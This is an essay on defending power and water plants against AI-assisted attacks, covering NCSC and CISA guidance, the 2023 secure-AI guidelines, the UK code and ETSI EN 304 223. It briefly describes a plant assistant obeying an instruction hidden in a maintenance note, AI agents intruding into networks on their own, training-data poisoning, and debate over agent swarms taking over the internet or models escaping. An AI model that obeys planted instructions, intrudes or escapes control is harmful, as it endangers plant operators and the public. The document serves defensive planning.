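In May 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, argued in the agency's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* that every organisation has "technical debt", a backlog of technical problems that builds up when people put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Skilled people with AI can now exploit that debt at scale. Computer Weekly quoted Whitehouse predicting a "forced correction", in which suppliers disclose many flaws and customers face a rush of updates.

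Faster exploitation is harder on plants, which patch much more slowly than offices. Suppose an office installs a fix 7 days after the supplier publishes it, and a plant installs it after 60. If attackers take 30 days from publication to exploit the flaw, the office is patched in time and the plant is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the office is exposed for 4 days and the plant for 57.

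Much of that change had already happened by May 2025, when the NCSC said the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days and judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Cutting it from three days to one would add only two days to the plant's exposure.

The growing number of flaws probably matters more now. On average, a system has r × d known but unpatched flaws, where r is the number of new flaws per month and d is the delay, in months, before the owner installs a fix. At two new flaws a month, the plant in the example averages four unpatched flaws and the office about half of one. If AI-assisted searches raise the rate to ten a month, the plant averages 20 and the office two or three.

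Many of these flaws do little harm if attackers can't reach them. A plant that can't patch any faster can still reduce the number of systems exposed to attackers. This is why Whitehouse told Gray (2026), in *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, that "patch faster" gets organisations only so far. Whitehouse's guidance starts with the systems that face the public internet. A water company might find that anyone with the address can open a pumping station's control page. It could take the page off the internet and have engineers connect through a monitored gateway that asks for a second proof of identity.

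Old equipment needs this protection most, since some of it will never get another patch. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, highlighted in its summary of the post that patching alone may not be enough for legacy systems.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Within months of these warnings, PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, needed emergency fixes. Security researchers had audited it with OpenAI and Google models and found two critical flaws, and the project released the fixes on 21 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

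Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Edinburgh's city council took its website offline, O'Sullivan reports. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. But nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

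The NCSC was right about the discovery of old flaws and the rush to fix them. The feared wave of attacks had not arrived five days after the fixes, although that is a short time. Defenders also had some luck, because the people who found the flaws reported them. A hostile state might have kept the flaws secret, leaving defenders with no fix to install.

The episode is less reassuring about power and water systems. A website's owner can update it in an afternoon or take it offline for a day, but a water company can't shut down its pumps. The company may also not know that it has PHP if a vendor used it in the settings page of a monitoring device. A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of a piece of software, would let the company look this up instead of waiting for each vendor to reply.

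### Intrusions by AI agents

The NCSC's tone became more urgent in December. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh argued that the progress of the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A month earlier, Horne had stressed that AI had not invented new ways to attack. These claims are compatible because a model can become far better at known techniques without inventing any. But as models improve, it becomes less safe to assume that attackers will keep doing the main work themselves.

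CISA already treats AI agents as intruders. Eddy (2026) writes in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA, in guidance from late November 2026, reported intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. These reports are more direct evidence than a forecast, but they don't show that anyone reached a control system, since an intrusion at a power company may go no further than the office network.

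CISA called for faster containment, tighter access controls and advance authorization. Containment means cutting intruders off before they can reach other systems. Tighter access controls limit what an intruder can reach with a stolen account. Advance authorization lets a night-shift analyst disconnect a server without waiting for managers to approve it. An AI agent working at machine speed may finish its attack during that wait.

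Plants need to be more careful than offices about which disconnections they authorise. Cutting a vendor's remote connection at two in the morning usually does little harm, but cutting off a controller could interrupt chlorine dosing. Engineers therefore have to work out beforehand which links they can cut while the process keeps running safely, and staff have to practise working without them.

### Are established controls enough?

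Many security professionals think the alarm has gone too far. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collected their views in September. They were mostly discussing AI agents that had broken into systems without an attacker directing them, but several of their arguments apply to attackers too. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne criticised the "magical thinking" that AI will be able to hack, and therefore control, everything. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, recommended that companies take the familiar measures of monitoring what agents do, limiting their permissions and looking for abnormal behaviour.

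Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, persist or escape the police.

Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, argued that Anthropic's best models have no chance of copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". This is a reasonable answer to fears of an escaped model, but it is less reassuring about human attackers, who can use the model through an account without moving it from its data centre.

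The NCSC shares some of this optimism. It expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can put sensors in them, change them and define acceptable behaviour. Plants have only part of this advantage. Their processes are regular, so an odd command should stand out, but the false alarms at SWaT show how hard it is to use that regularity to detect attacks. And an owner who needs the vendor's approval for every change cannot freely change the system.

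The sceptics' argument also depends on organisations using the controls, and many don't. In November 2023, ransomware crippled Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles. O'Sullivan cites an audit which found that many of the weaknesses behind the attack had been identified in 2021–22 but not fixed. The attack did not require better AI, and ordinary maintenance might have prevented it. Small organisations could once hope that nobody would bother to look for their weaknesses, but that becomes less likely as searching gets easier. Established controls probably do stop most attacks, including those that use AI, but this helps a small water company without a security team much less than a large power company with one.

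The British government wants to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Its Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot, then expanded into live government networks, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. Martin reports that the government is also putting £70 million into a centre that will look for flaws across infrastructure and the wider economy. A further £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that detect and block attacks inside organisations.

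Finding more flaws helps a plant only if someone can then fix or shield them. Automatic blocking also carries a risk, because an AI agent could mistake an engineer's command to close a valve for an attack, block it and cause an accident.

### What this asks of AI providers

An AI provider can decide who gets its most capable models and when, though it can't speed up a plant's maintenance. In May 2026, providers were keeping powerful bug-finding tools such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview from the public while software vendors used them to fix their own products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

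The value of such a head start to infrastructure depends on its length. Suppose vendors get a model 90 days before everyone else, including attackers, and take 60 days to find a flaw and publish a fix. An office that patches in 7 days is protected by day 67. A plant that needs 60 days to patch isn't protected until day 120, so it is exposed for 30 days after attackers get the model. A provider that wants to protect plants would have to make the head start long enough for their slower patching, and give early access to makers of industrial controllers as well as large software companies.

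Limits on access can also hinder defenders. Outside researchers used AI to find the PHP flaws, and a rule strict enough to stop every criminal might also have stopped them. To reduce this risk, providers can check who their users are and reserve the most dangerous capabilities for people who can show that they do defensive work. They also need to watch for misuse from approved customers' accounts, since attackers can steal them. Any limit becomes much less effective once another developer releases a comparable model without one.

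Restricting models does not fix the flaws themselves, which are mostly in other companies' products. Whitehouse wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the commercial incentives to do so are too weak. Malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, according to government research that Constantin cites. The government plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. As described, the proposal would apply more naturally to a vendor whose controller contains a flaw than to an AI provider whose model helped someone find it.

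## The 2023 guidelines for AI developers and the British code that followed

Britain has not yet decided whether technology companies should be liable for insecure products, but since 2023 security agencies have asked AI companies to accept more of the responsibility voluntarily. In late November of that year, the NCSC and CISA released *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which CISA (2023) presented as a complement to the US voluntary commitments on safe and secure AI.

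Twenty-three organisations from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines. They included agencies from every G7 country and from Chile, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea, but none from China or India. Some of the companies that the agencies wanted to influence, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, contributed to the text.

The agencies wanted to act before AI products became too widespread to fix. When the NCSC announced the guidelines, it recalled a June 2023 warning by Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, about the dangers of retrofitting security into AI systems years later. Operators of industrial plants already face this problem with their older controllers.

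### What the guidelines ask of a provider

The agencies define a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The water utility described earlier buys pump-failure software from its equipment vendor, which got the model from a third firm. The vendor is a provider because it sells the product under its own name. It is also a user of the third firm's model, and that firm has duties towards it.

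The guidelines cover four stages of an AI system's life cycle, starting with secure design. The provider first asks whether the task needs AI at all. It then assesses how users and wider society would be affected if an attacker took over the AI component or if it behaved unexpectedly. If the component can trigger actions, the provider restricts which ones. The agencies also say that a simpler, more transparent model may be a better choice than a large one that is hard to interpret. The SWaT results support this, since an old statistical method resisted poisoning far better than a neural network did in those tests.

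Secure development largely concerns the components that go into a product. A provider that builds on another firm's model should treat the model file as untrusted code, scanning it and opening it in isolation, because some formats can run commands on the computer that opens them. The provider should also document its data, models and prompts. For mission-critical systems, it should have an alternative ready in case a component fails to meet security criteria.

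At the deployment stage, the provider protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from theft and tampering. As soon as training ends, it computes a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, so customers can check that they received the right model. The provider releases the product only after security tests and gives customers good audit logs at no extra charge. Without free logs, a small utility may find after a break-in that it never bought the records it needs to investigate.

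The last stage is operation and maintenance. The provider watches for sudden and gradual changes in the model's behaviour, logs inputs where privacy law allows, and shares what it learns about attacks. It tests major updates as if they were new versions, because changing the data or even a prompt can change what the system does.

### Can the provider carry the burden?

All of this is based on secure by design, the principle that a product's maker should do more of the work of securing it than its buyer. One argument for it is that some buyers won't change an insecure default setting. Suppose a vendor sells a monitoring product to 500 utilities with remote access switched on and advises them to switch it off. If nine in ten do so, 50 remain exposed. If the vendor ships the product with remote access off, only the utilities that turn it on are exposed.

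The agencies add that AI users typically lack the "visibility and/or expertise" to understand, evaluate or address the risks. A utility can't read a neural network to predict what it will do, and the utility's acceptance tests may miss tampering at the supplier. The provider at least has the training data and the test results. The agencies therefore want providers to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Where a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell those users what they are accepting and how to use the product safely.

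The argument works well for the model itself, but a plant's security also depends on choices that its operator makes:

- **The alarm threshold.** As at SWaT, a threshold that once worked can stop fitting when the plant changes. No default suits every plant, and a supplier that never sees the current readings can't choose the right value.
- **Permissions.** A vendor supplies an assistant that can only read plant data. To save time, the utility connects it to an account that can also change pump settings. Someone then hides an instruction in a maintenance note, and the assistant follows it. A better model might have ignored the note, but it was the utility that gave the assistant access to the pumps.
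- **The cloud link.** The product needs only a one-way export of readings, but a contractor sets up a permanent two-way connection because it is easier to support.
- **Retraining.** The utility refreshes a model with its own archived readings, mislabelled incidents included, and the provider may never see those records.

Secure defaults help with permissions and the cloud link, because the utility or its contractor has to act to make the system less safe. The vendor can make that step difficult or leave the option out. Defaults do little for the threshold or the retraining data, where the right choice depends on the plant. Customers cannot inspect the model, which is a good reason not to make them vouch for it, but they still have to understand their own plants. The agencies partly accept this, since they ask providers to state clearly which aspects of security users are responsible for.

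The guidelines call for providers to include automated updates by default in every product, which is wrong for many plants. This default is sensible for an office program, whose users might otherwise never install a fix. In a control system, an automatic update bypasses the testing that NIST recommends and could change a model's behaviour while the process is running. A better solution for plants, from the same passage of the guidelines, is to offer preview access and separately numbered versions, so that a customer can test the new model before leaving the old one.

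### The follow-up documents of 2024 and 2025

In April 2024, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for customers that run another organisation's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the system is valuable and the threat is high. One example would be a utility that runs a vendor's model on a server in its control building.

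The document is much closer to a technician's checklist than the 2023 guidelines are. The organisation should require the main developer to supply a threat model, which describes how someone might attack the system and what the developer has done about it. It should inspect an imported model in a separate secure zone before allowing it onto the business network. Administrators should use a phishing-resistant login. The organisation should fully evaluate the accuracy, performance and security of each new version of the model before putting it into service.

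This fills the gap for permissions and connections, but only for customers with the staff to do it. The agencies' guidance also doesn't cover organisations that use an AI service run by someone else. This leaves out a small water company that rents its anomaly detector from a vendor's cloud, and such a company is the least able to check what the vendor does.

*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025, covers the data used to train and run AI models. The NSA's centre wrote it with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, and its intended readers include infrastructure operators. It covers three risks: data from outside suppliers, maliciously altered data, and data drift.

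The main addition is a method for tracking data. An organisation records each dataset's origin in a log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. It hashes the data and checks the hashes again before training. Anyone who makes an authorised change signs it digitally, so unsigned changes are easy to spot.

These checks address a known weakness of datasets that developers collect from the web. Such a dataset is often a list of addresses, and each developer downloads the pages separately. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain expire, an attacker can buy the domain and put poisoned material at the old address. A developer who downloads the dataset later gets that material instead of the original page. If the compilers published hashes of the original pages, the developer can detect and discard the replacements.

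Hashes would be less useful against the kind of poisoning that researchers simulated with SWaT's data. They would expose an intruder who edited the plant's archive after someone had computed the hashes, but not a technician's failure to label an incident, because that mistake would already be in the data when it was hashed.

### The British code of practice

The British government was turning the 2023 guidelines into a code that companies could claim to meet. It consulted on a draft from May to August 2024 and received 123 responses, of which 80% supported the approach and 11% opposed it, according to slides in the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. The main complaint was that organisations wanted more help with implementation. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) states that officials commissioned a separate guide from John Sotiropoulos,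 a security architect at the software company Kainos.

The UK government published the final text, its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, on 31 January 2025. The code has 13 principles in five phases, which are the four stages in the 2023 guidelines plus the end of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles | An example, with its verb |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 staff awareness, 2 secure design, 3 threats and risks, 4 human responsibility | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs (shall) |
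| Development | 5 assets, 6 infrastructure, 7 supply chain, 8 documentation, 9 testing | Re-run evaluations on a released model before using it (shall) |
| Deployment | 10 communication with users and others affected | Tell users about limitations and possible failures (shall) |
| Maintenance | 11 updates, 12 monitoring | Test a major update as if it were a new version (should) |
| End of life | 13 disposal of data and models | Securely delete the data of a retired model (shall) |

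The code replaces the division between provider and user with five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators deploy one in their own infrastructure or, under contract, for a client. Data Custodians control the data and decide who may use them. End-users work with the system, and Affected Entities are people and technologies that it affects only indirectly. In the pump example, the third firm and probably the vendor are Developers. The utility is the System Operator and also a Data Custodian, because it controls the pump readings. Its maintenance planners are End-users.

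A company that sells AI models or components but neither develops nor deploys them is "not likely to be in scope" of the British code. The government expects other codes, on software and corporate governance, to cover such a company. In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies counted anyone who commissioned an AI system and sold it under their own name as a provider. An equipment vendor that only resells a model could therefore have fewer AI-specific duties under the code than under the guidelines, but a vendor that adapts the model is a Developer under the code.

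In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The code is voluntary, but a company that claims to follow it must meet the requirements. Of the code's 72 numbered provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should".

Several things that a utility would most want from its supplier are only recommendations. The code requires a Developer to test a model before release and keep an audit trail of the system's design, but only recommends sharing the test findings and documentation with System Operators. It also recommends, but does not require, new tests after a major update and preview access to new versions. The Developer must tell System Operators about threats it can't resolve, but doesn't have to provide the evidence behind the warning.

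The code also gives the customer, or System Operator, more to do. The operator must test the system before deployment, log what it does, plan for recovery from attacks on it, and re-run evaluations on models it intends to use. This is a reasonable correction because so much depends on how the system is configured. The code also drops the 2023 guidelines' call for automated updates by default. But few small utilities have anyone who could evaluate a neural network. The code eases the burden somewhat by letting System Operators consider cost when they choose controls, in line with "their corporate risk tolerance". That is an odd standard for a water company, because the people it supplies bear much of the risk.

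### From the code to a European standard

The government had always meant the code to become an international standard, and it submitted the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies and governments from well beyond Europe. ETSI published the result in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. The specification has 13 core principles and, under them, 72 "trackable principles", the same numbers as in the British code (ETSI, 2025).

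A European standard, EN 304 223, followed after three months of formal approval by national standards bodies, and it replaces the specification as the version to cite. According to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the standard was adopted on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025.

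The standard differs little from the code. It explains how Developers and System Operators relate to the providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act, and it extends the definition of System Operators to include organisations that maintain a system after installing it. Its definition of End-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", which ETSI's editors evidently carried over from the British text.

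Adoption by every national body does not make the standard compulsory. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under "Directives or regulations". Some other European standards, such as the one the European Commission announced in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, do support a legal duty.

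The British government promised to update its code to mirror the ETSI standard, which was itself based on the code. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), a notice from the technology industry's trade association, said in January that this would happen soon, but the government's page for the code still showed no update in May 2026. The two texts are so similar that this makes little practical difference, but a buyer who wants the current version should cite EN 304 223.

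In June 2026, ETSI added to the series a specification for the computing platforms on which AI models train and run (ETSI, 2026). It is also preparing a report that applies the standard to generative AI. The standard doesn't mention AI agents, but Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible committee, was due to present it at a conference in October as a baseline for dealing with them. Its provision most relevant to agents limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs.

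### Two requirements from guideline to standard

The table shows how two requirements moved from guideline to standard: recording where training data came from and giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities.

| Text | Training data | Reports of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, November 2023 | The provider's documentation includes the sources of its training data | The provider keeps lines of communication open and consents to researchers looking for flaws |
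| UK code, January 2025 | Developers "shall" document how they got public data, where it came from and how they use it; the record "should" include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time | Developers and System Operators "shall" publish a clear and accessible disclosure policy |
| EN 304 223, December 2025 | The same wording, as provisions 5.2.4-2 and 5.2.4-2.1 | The same wording, as provision 5.2.2-4 |

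Under the guidelines, a provider could satisfy the request about training data with a sentence such as "we used public web pages and licensed manuals". An outside assessor could check little beyond whether the provider had written that sentence. Under the code, the assessor can pick a page from the training set and ask when the Developer downloaded it. The assessor can also pose a hypothetical incident and ask whether the model trained on anything downloaded from a certain website while an attacker controlled it, say from 3 to 9 March. A Developer that has recorded addresses and dates can answer. The UK government says the record is meant for answering such questions, because developers tend to discover poisoning after training, if at all.

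Even so, recording the address and date is only a "should", so a Developer could leave them out and still claim to meet every requirement. The detailed provision also applies only to publicly available data. A model that monitors a water plant learns mainly from the plant's own readings, which are private. For those, the Developer has to keep an audit trail of its datasets, but naming their sources is only a recommendation. The minimum record also doesn't include a hash of each item, which would show whether a page had changed since the download. *AI Data Security* recommended such hashes four months later.

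The requirement on vulnerabilities became easier to test but narrower. Anyone can check a company's website for a disclosure policy. The provision leaves out consent to security research, which is harder to check, so a policy that invites reports but threatens researchers with legal action might pass. Deterring outside researchers would be a real loss, since they found the PHP flaws in 2026.

The wording of both requirements stayed the same when the code became a standard, but each gained a permanent number in a document that buyers across Europe can cite. The change also gave ETSI a reason to write TS 104 216, a specification for assessing systems against the standard. In January 2026, techUK described the specification as still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. Until it does, two assessors could ask for different evidence and reach different verdicts on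 the same product.

Some provisions will be hard to test even with a method. One requires Developers and System Operators to make sure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" but doesn't define a passing result. For a detector like those at SWaT, the result would depend on how many signals an attacker could plausibly control and how low a score would be acceptable for the plant, and the standard specifies neither.

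### How a voluntary text gains force

An earlier British code is the best evidence that this route can work. In 2018 the government published 13 voluntary guidelines for internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and baby monitors. ETSI turned them into a specification in 2019 and a European standard in 2020, then published a separate document on how to test products against that standard. Germany's information security office said the test document made results comparable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. In April 2024, Britain made three of the guidelines legally binding. Manufacturers can't use default passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess, they must say how long they will provide security updates, and they must publish a way to report vulnerabilities.

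The AI code has so far followed the same path as the code for consumer devices, but it may not become law. The three consumer device demands that became law were simple, and a tester can check for a default password in a minute. Of the AI standard's provisions, the disclosure policy is the most obvious candidate for legislation, while resistance to adversarial attack is among the least obvious. The consumer device law also took more than five years to arrive, and AI products would change a great deal in that time.

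Without a new law, a utility can write into a tender that suppliers must meet EN 304 223, and a supplier that signs the contract must then do what the standard otherwise only recommends. The text is free and 16 pages long, so even a small company can attach it to a contract. Under the standard, a Developer or System Operator that uses an external provider "should ensure" that this provider follows it too. In the pump example, this would extend the utility's requirement to the third firm, with which the utility has no contract.

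There is less evidence that buyers are doing this. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, describes British policy as moving towards the use of standards, procurement and product regulation. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that promotes the use of AI standards, suggests training, workshops and conformity assessment to spread this one. These are plans and hopes, and neither source gives an example of a utility that rejected a supplier over the standard. A large power company could probably insist on the standard, but a small water company that depends on one vendor for its controllers might have to accept what it offers, unless several utilities made the same demand together.

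Insurers can give companies a reason to follow a recommendation, as they have with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Many ask applicants for cyber cover whether they use it. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy, alleging that the customer, an electronics manufacturer called International Control Services, had answered that question falsely. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could ask about EN 304 223 in the same way, but there seems to be no public case of one doing so. That question would also be harder to answer truthfully than the one about multi-factor authentication, because without an agreed method of assessment a company can't be sure that its AI system meets all 49 provisions that contain a "shall".

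## The December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology

ETSI's standard applies to any AI system. On 3 December 2025, five days before the standard's adoption, CISA and its partners published guidance specifically on AI in operational technology (OT). They wrote it for infrastructure owners and operators and set out four principles: understand AI, consider its use in OT, establish governance and assurance, and embed oversight and failsafes. The guidance covers OT vendors and AI providers mainly through what operators should demand of them.

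### Understanding AI

The agencies first list ten risks, including model drift, poor data, false alarms and the loss of staff skills. They expect each operator to assess these risks for its own equipment, agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for what, and train its staff. These steps should keep people from acting on a wrong output, or from missing a fault because the model missed it.

Much of the training teaches staff how to challenge a model's output. The agencies suggest comparing it with other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or what staff can see and hear for themselves. That evidence has to be independent, because an attacker who alters several readings together, as in some of the SWaT experiments, could make a second networked sensor match the first. Someone looking into the tank would still see the real level.

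Staff may also use AI tools at a plant that its owner never bought. Robb (2026) writes in *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* that staff at power plants and pipelines widely use ChatGPT and similar tools, and will turn to their phones if the company bans these tools. An engineer who pastes a network diagram into a chatbot gives away some of the data that attackers value most, and the diagram may stay accurate for years. Contracts with OT vendors don't cover that chatbot, so the operator has to rely on training, and probably on offering an approved tool that people are willing to use.

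### Deciding whether the plant needs AI

Under the second principle, an operator asks whether another technology, especially one it already has, would do the job. Otherwise the plant may take on new hardware, connections and ways to break down for a small gain. However, Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, describes boards and investors pushing companies to adopt AI, which leaves less time for testing and reduces scrutiny of new suppliers. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial security products.

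An early version of GE Vernova's turbine assistant used an AI agent to plan each search of the control logic. The agent only ever chose among eight kinds of search, so the engineers replaced it with simpler, fixed procedures. Fu and Gabriel report that on 40 test questions, this cut the text the model had to process to a twentieth and the typical response time to a third.

The agencies illustrate the decision with a fictional company that wants a model to predict failures of an industrial generator. The model needs past sensor readings and maintenance records. The company has to protect the data it collects and log who uses it. False alarms must be rare, and alarms must come with enough context to act on. The case also includes five figures, and the company still has something to decide about each.

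| Figure | What the company wants | What it still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Warning before a potential failure | What share of failures the model must catch |
| 80% | A ceiling on the network bandwidth used to collect data | Whether the ceiling includes other traffic |
| 25% | Less downtime | Less than in which period, and over how long a trial |
| 15% | Lower maintenance costs | Whether the cost of the AI counts |
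| 10% | Better overall equipment effectiveness | Where the improvement would come from |

Suppose the company has 20 generators, and each breaks down about once every five years, for about four breakdowns a year in total. The company first checks whether an ordinary vibration alarm with a fixed limit would give enough warning. If not, it runs the model on ten years of records, which contain about 40 breakdowns, and counts how many the model would have predicted 30 days ahead. Then it runs the model alongside the existing maintenance schedule and doesn't let anyone skip an inspection because of its predictions.

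If breakdowns cause 400 hours of downtime a year at $2,000 an hour, cutting that downtime by 25% would save $200,000. If maintenance costs $1 million a year, cutting it by 15% would save another $150,000. The company should go ahead only if the product costs well under $350,000 a year, including extra network equipment and testing each new version.

The target of a 10% increase in overall equipment effectiveness is hard to reach. This measure is usually the product of the share of planned time that a machine runs, its speed as a fraction of its rated speed, and the share of its output that is good. Cutting downtime by a quarter raises it by 10% only if the machine had been down about 29% of the time. The generators in this example are down for 0.2% of the year, so the same cut would raise it by less than 0.1%. The company would have to get the rest from other improvements or drop the target.

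The agencies do not specify a rate for "rare" alarms. If the model assesses each generator once a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 70 false warnings a year, compared with four breakdowns. A one-year trial would also provide little evidence of whether the model reduces breakdowns. If they happen at random, the company has a 43% chance of three or fewer in a year even if the model prevents none.

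It is unclear whether the bandwidth ceiling applies to data collection alone or to all network traffic. If data collection takes up 64% of the bandwidth and control messages another 20%, collection alone is under the ceiling, but the 84% total is over it. The more cautious interpretation is to count all traffic, since control messages have to arrive on time.

More seriously, the only risk listed in the case is that a wrong prediction leads someone to replace equipment too early. A missed failure could cost far more, especially if staff had come to trust the model and put off inspections. The company also has no plan for losing the product. Lee asks what continuity commitments AI vendors give, and whether a plant could run manually or on older systems if an AI application disappeared overnight. For a maintenance forecast, the company could fairly easily keep its old schedule up to date and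 go back to it.

The agencies don't say whether the company in this case should proceed. Given these numbers, a sensible company would do so if the model caught most of the 40 past breakdowns, raised few enough false alarms for staff to check each one, and cost clearly less than it saved.

### Six demands on vendors

An operator can only assess AI that it knows about. Diana Kelley of Noma Security wrote in CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure* that many security chiefs find AI features in other companies' software without clear disclosure. The agencies want operators to make six demands of their OT vendors. The table applies them to the water utility that buys pump-failure software containing a third firm's model.

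| Demand | In the case of the pump software | Can the utility check? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms on AI features | The vendor gives explicit details of every feature that uses AI and what it does | Partly, by comparing the list with the product |
| An SBOM and the model's supply chain | The vendor lists the software's components, and states whose model it uses and where that model runs | Hardly, without expert help |
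| Notice of improper advice or actions | The vendor warns the utility of any sign that the model can give bad advice or act wrongly | No, since silence may mean that nobody looked |
| Limits on data use | A policy settles whether the vendor may train on the pump readings, where it stores them, and how it sends and encrypts them | Only up to the point where the data leave |
| Operation without constant internet access | The software runs on site, or keeps working when the connection drops | Yes, by unplugging it |
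| An off switch for AI features | The utility decides when to turn predictions off, and the pumps keep running | Yes, by trying it |

The last two demands are the most useful to a buyer with little expertise, because a technician can test them in an afternoon. They also limit the damage if the vendor breaks its other promises. The agencies are oddly mild about internet access, telling operators to "require" information about embedded AI but only to "ask" whether a product can work without a constant connection.

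Such products do exist. One is the GE Vernova assistant, which has read-only access to the control logic.

A buyer may learn less about a model from an SBOM than they expect. The agencies note that the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so a vendor could meet the minimum without describing the training data. The G7 countries have discussed extra entries for AI. In the trade press, T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For* goes further than the six demands and recommends that electric utilities and co-operatives require vendors to document where their training data came from.

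The demand for notice covers more than ordinary vulnerability reporting, which is limited to flaws that an attacker could exploit. For example, a model may give bad advice about one type of pump without having such a flaw. The agencies also expect a warning when there is an "indication" of a problem, even without proof. They don't set a deadline for giving notice, so the utility should write one into the contract.

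### Data out, nothing back in

To keep a cloud link from becoming an attacker's way into the plant, the agencies prefer a push-based architecture, in which the plant sends out the data that the AI needs and the AI has no standing access back in. For the pump software, it could work like this:

1. The historian copies the last hour of pump readings, or a summary of them, to a server in a buffer zone between the plant and the office network.
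2. The server records the transfer and passes the data to the vendor's cloud.
3. The model estimates which pumps are likely to fail and sends its forecast to the office network.
4. A maintenance planner reads the forecast and, if it seems right, books a repair in the usual way.

An intruder in the vendor's systems could still falsify the forecast, but couldn't use the connection to stop a pump. Sending summaries also uses less bandwidth and exposes less about the plant.

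*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA published in April 2026 with four other US departments and agencies, adds practical detail. Under zero trust, defenders trust no connection merely because of where it comes from, and they assume an intruder is already inside the network. One tool for plants is the data diode, hardware that physically lets data pass in only one direction. A firewall can enforce the same rule in software, but a mistake in its settings can let data flow the other way.

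A strictly one-way connection creates problems when a model needs updating or a vendor has to repair a product remotely. CISA and its co-authors recommend that a server in the buffer zone download updates to security software and pass them on, and the same arrangement would suit a model that runs on site. Vendors who need to log in should go through a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only way in from outside. It requires a second proof of identity, can record the session, and can cut off the vendor's access when the maintenance period ends.

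The push architecture also rules out some uses of AI. For example, a cloud model can't adjust pump speeds every minute to save electricity, because it would need to send commands into the plant. An operator who wants that saving would do better to run the model on site, behind the plant's own controls.

### Governance and testing

The third principle, on governance and assurance, is meant to prevent models from running with nobody in charge of them. Under it, the operator brings together senior management, plant engineers and the security team, and assigns responsibility for the data, the model and the response when something goes wrong. The operator also audits the system regularly, and its security staff include attacks on AI when they consider how someone might break in.

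Operators should test an AI system in increasingly realistic conditions. They begin with simple tests on separate equipment, where mistakes do little harm, then move to realistic hardware that isn't running the plant, and only after that test the system in live operation. The second stage should reveal problems that simple tests miss. For example, a model might make good predictions on a laptop but flood an old controller with requests for data.

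Many utilities have no spare plant to test on. The agencies suggest testing on simulated controllers where physical effects don't matter, or asking the vendor what it tested and on which versions of other software. These methods work fairly well for finding incompatible software but poorly for checking whether the model works on the utility's own pumps, which the vendor has never seen.

### Keeping a person in charge and a way back

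Under the fourth principle, on oversight and failsafes, operators should keep an inventory of their AI components, monitor how those components behave, and make sure the process can continue without them, so that an AI failure does not cause the plant to fail.

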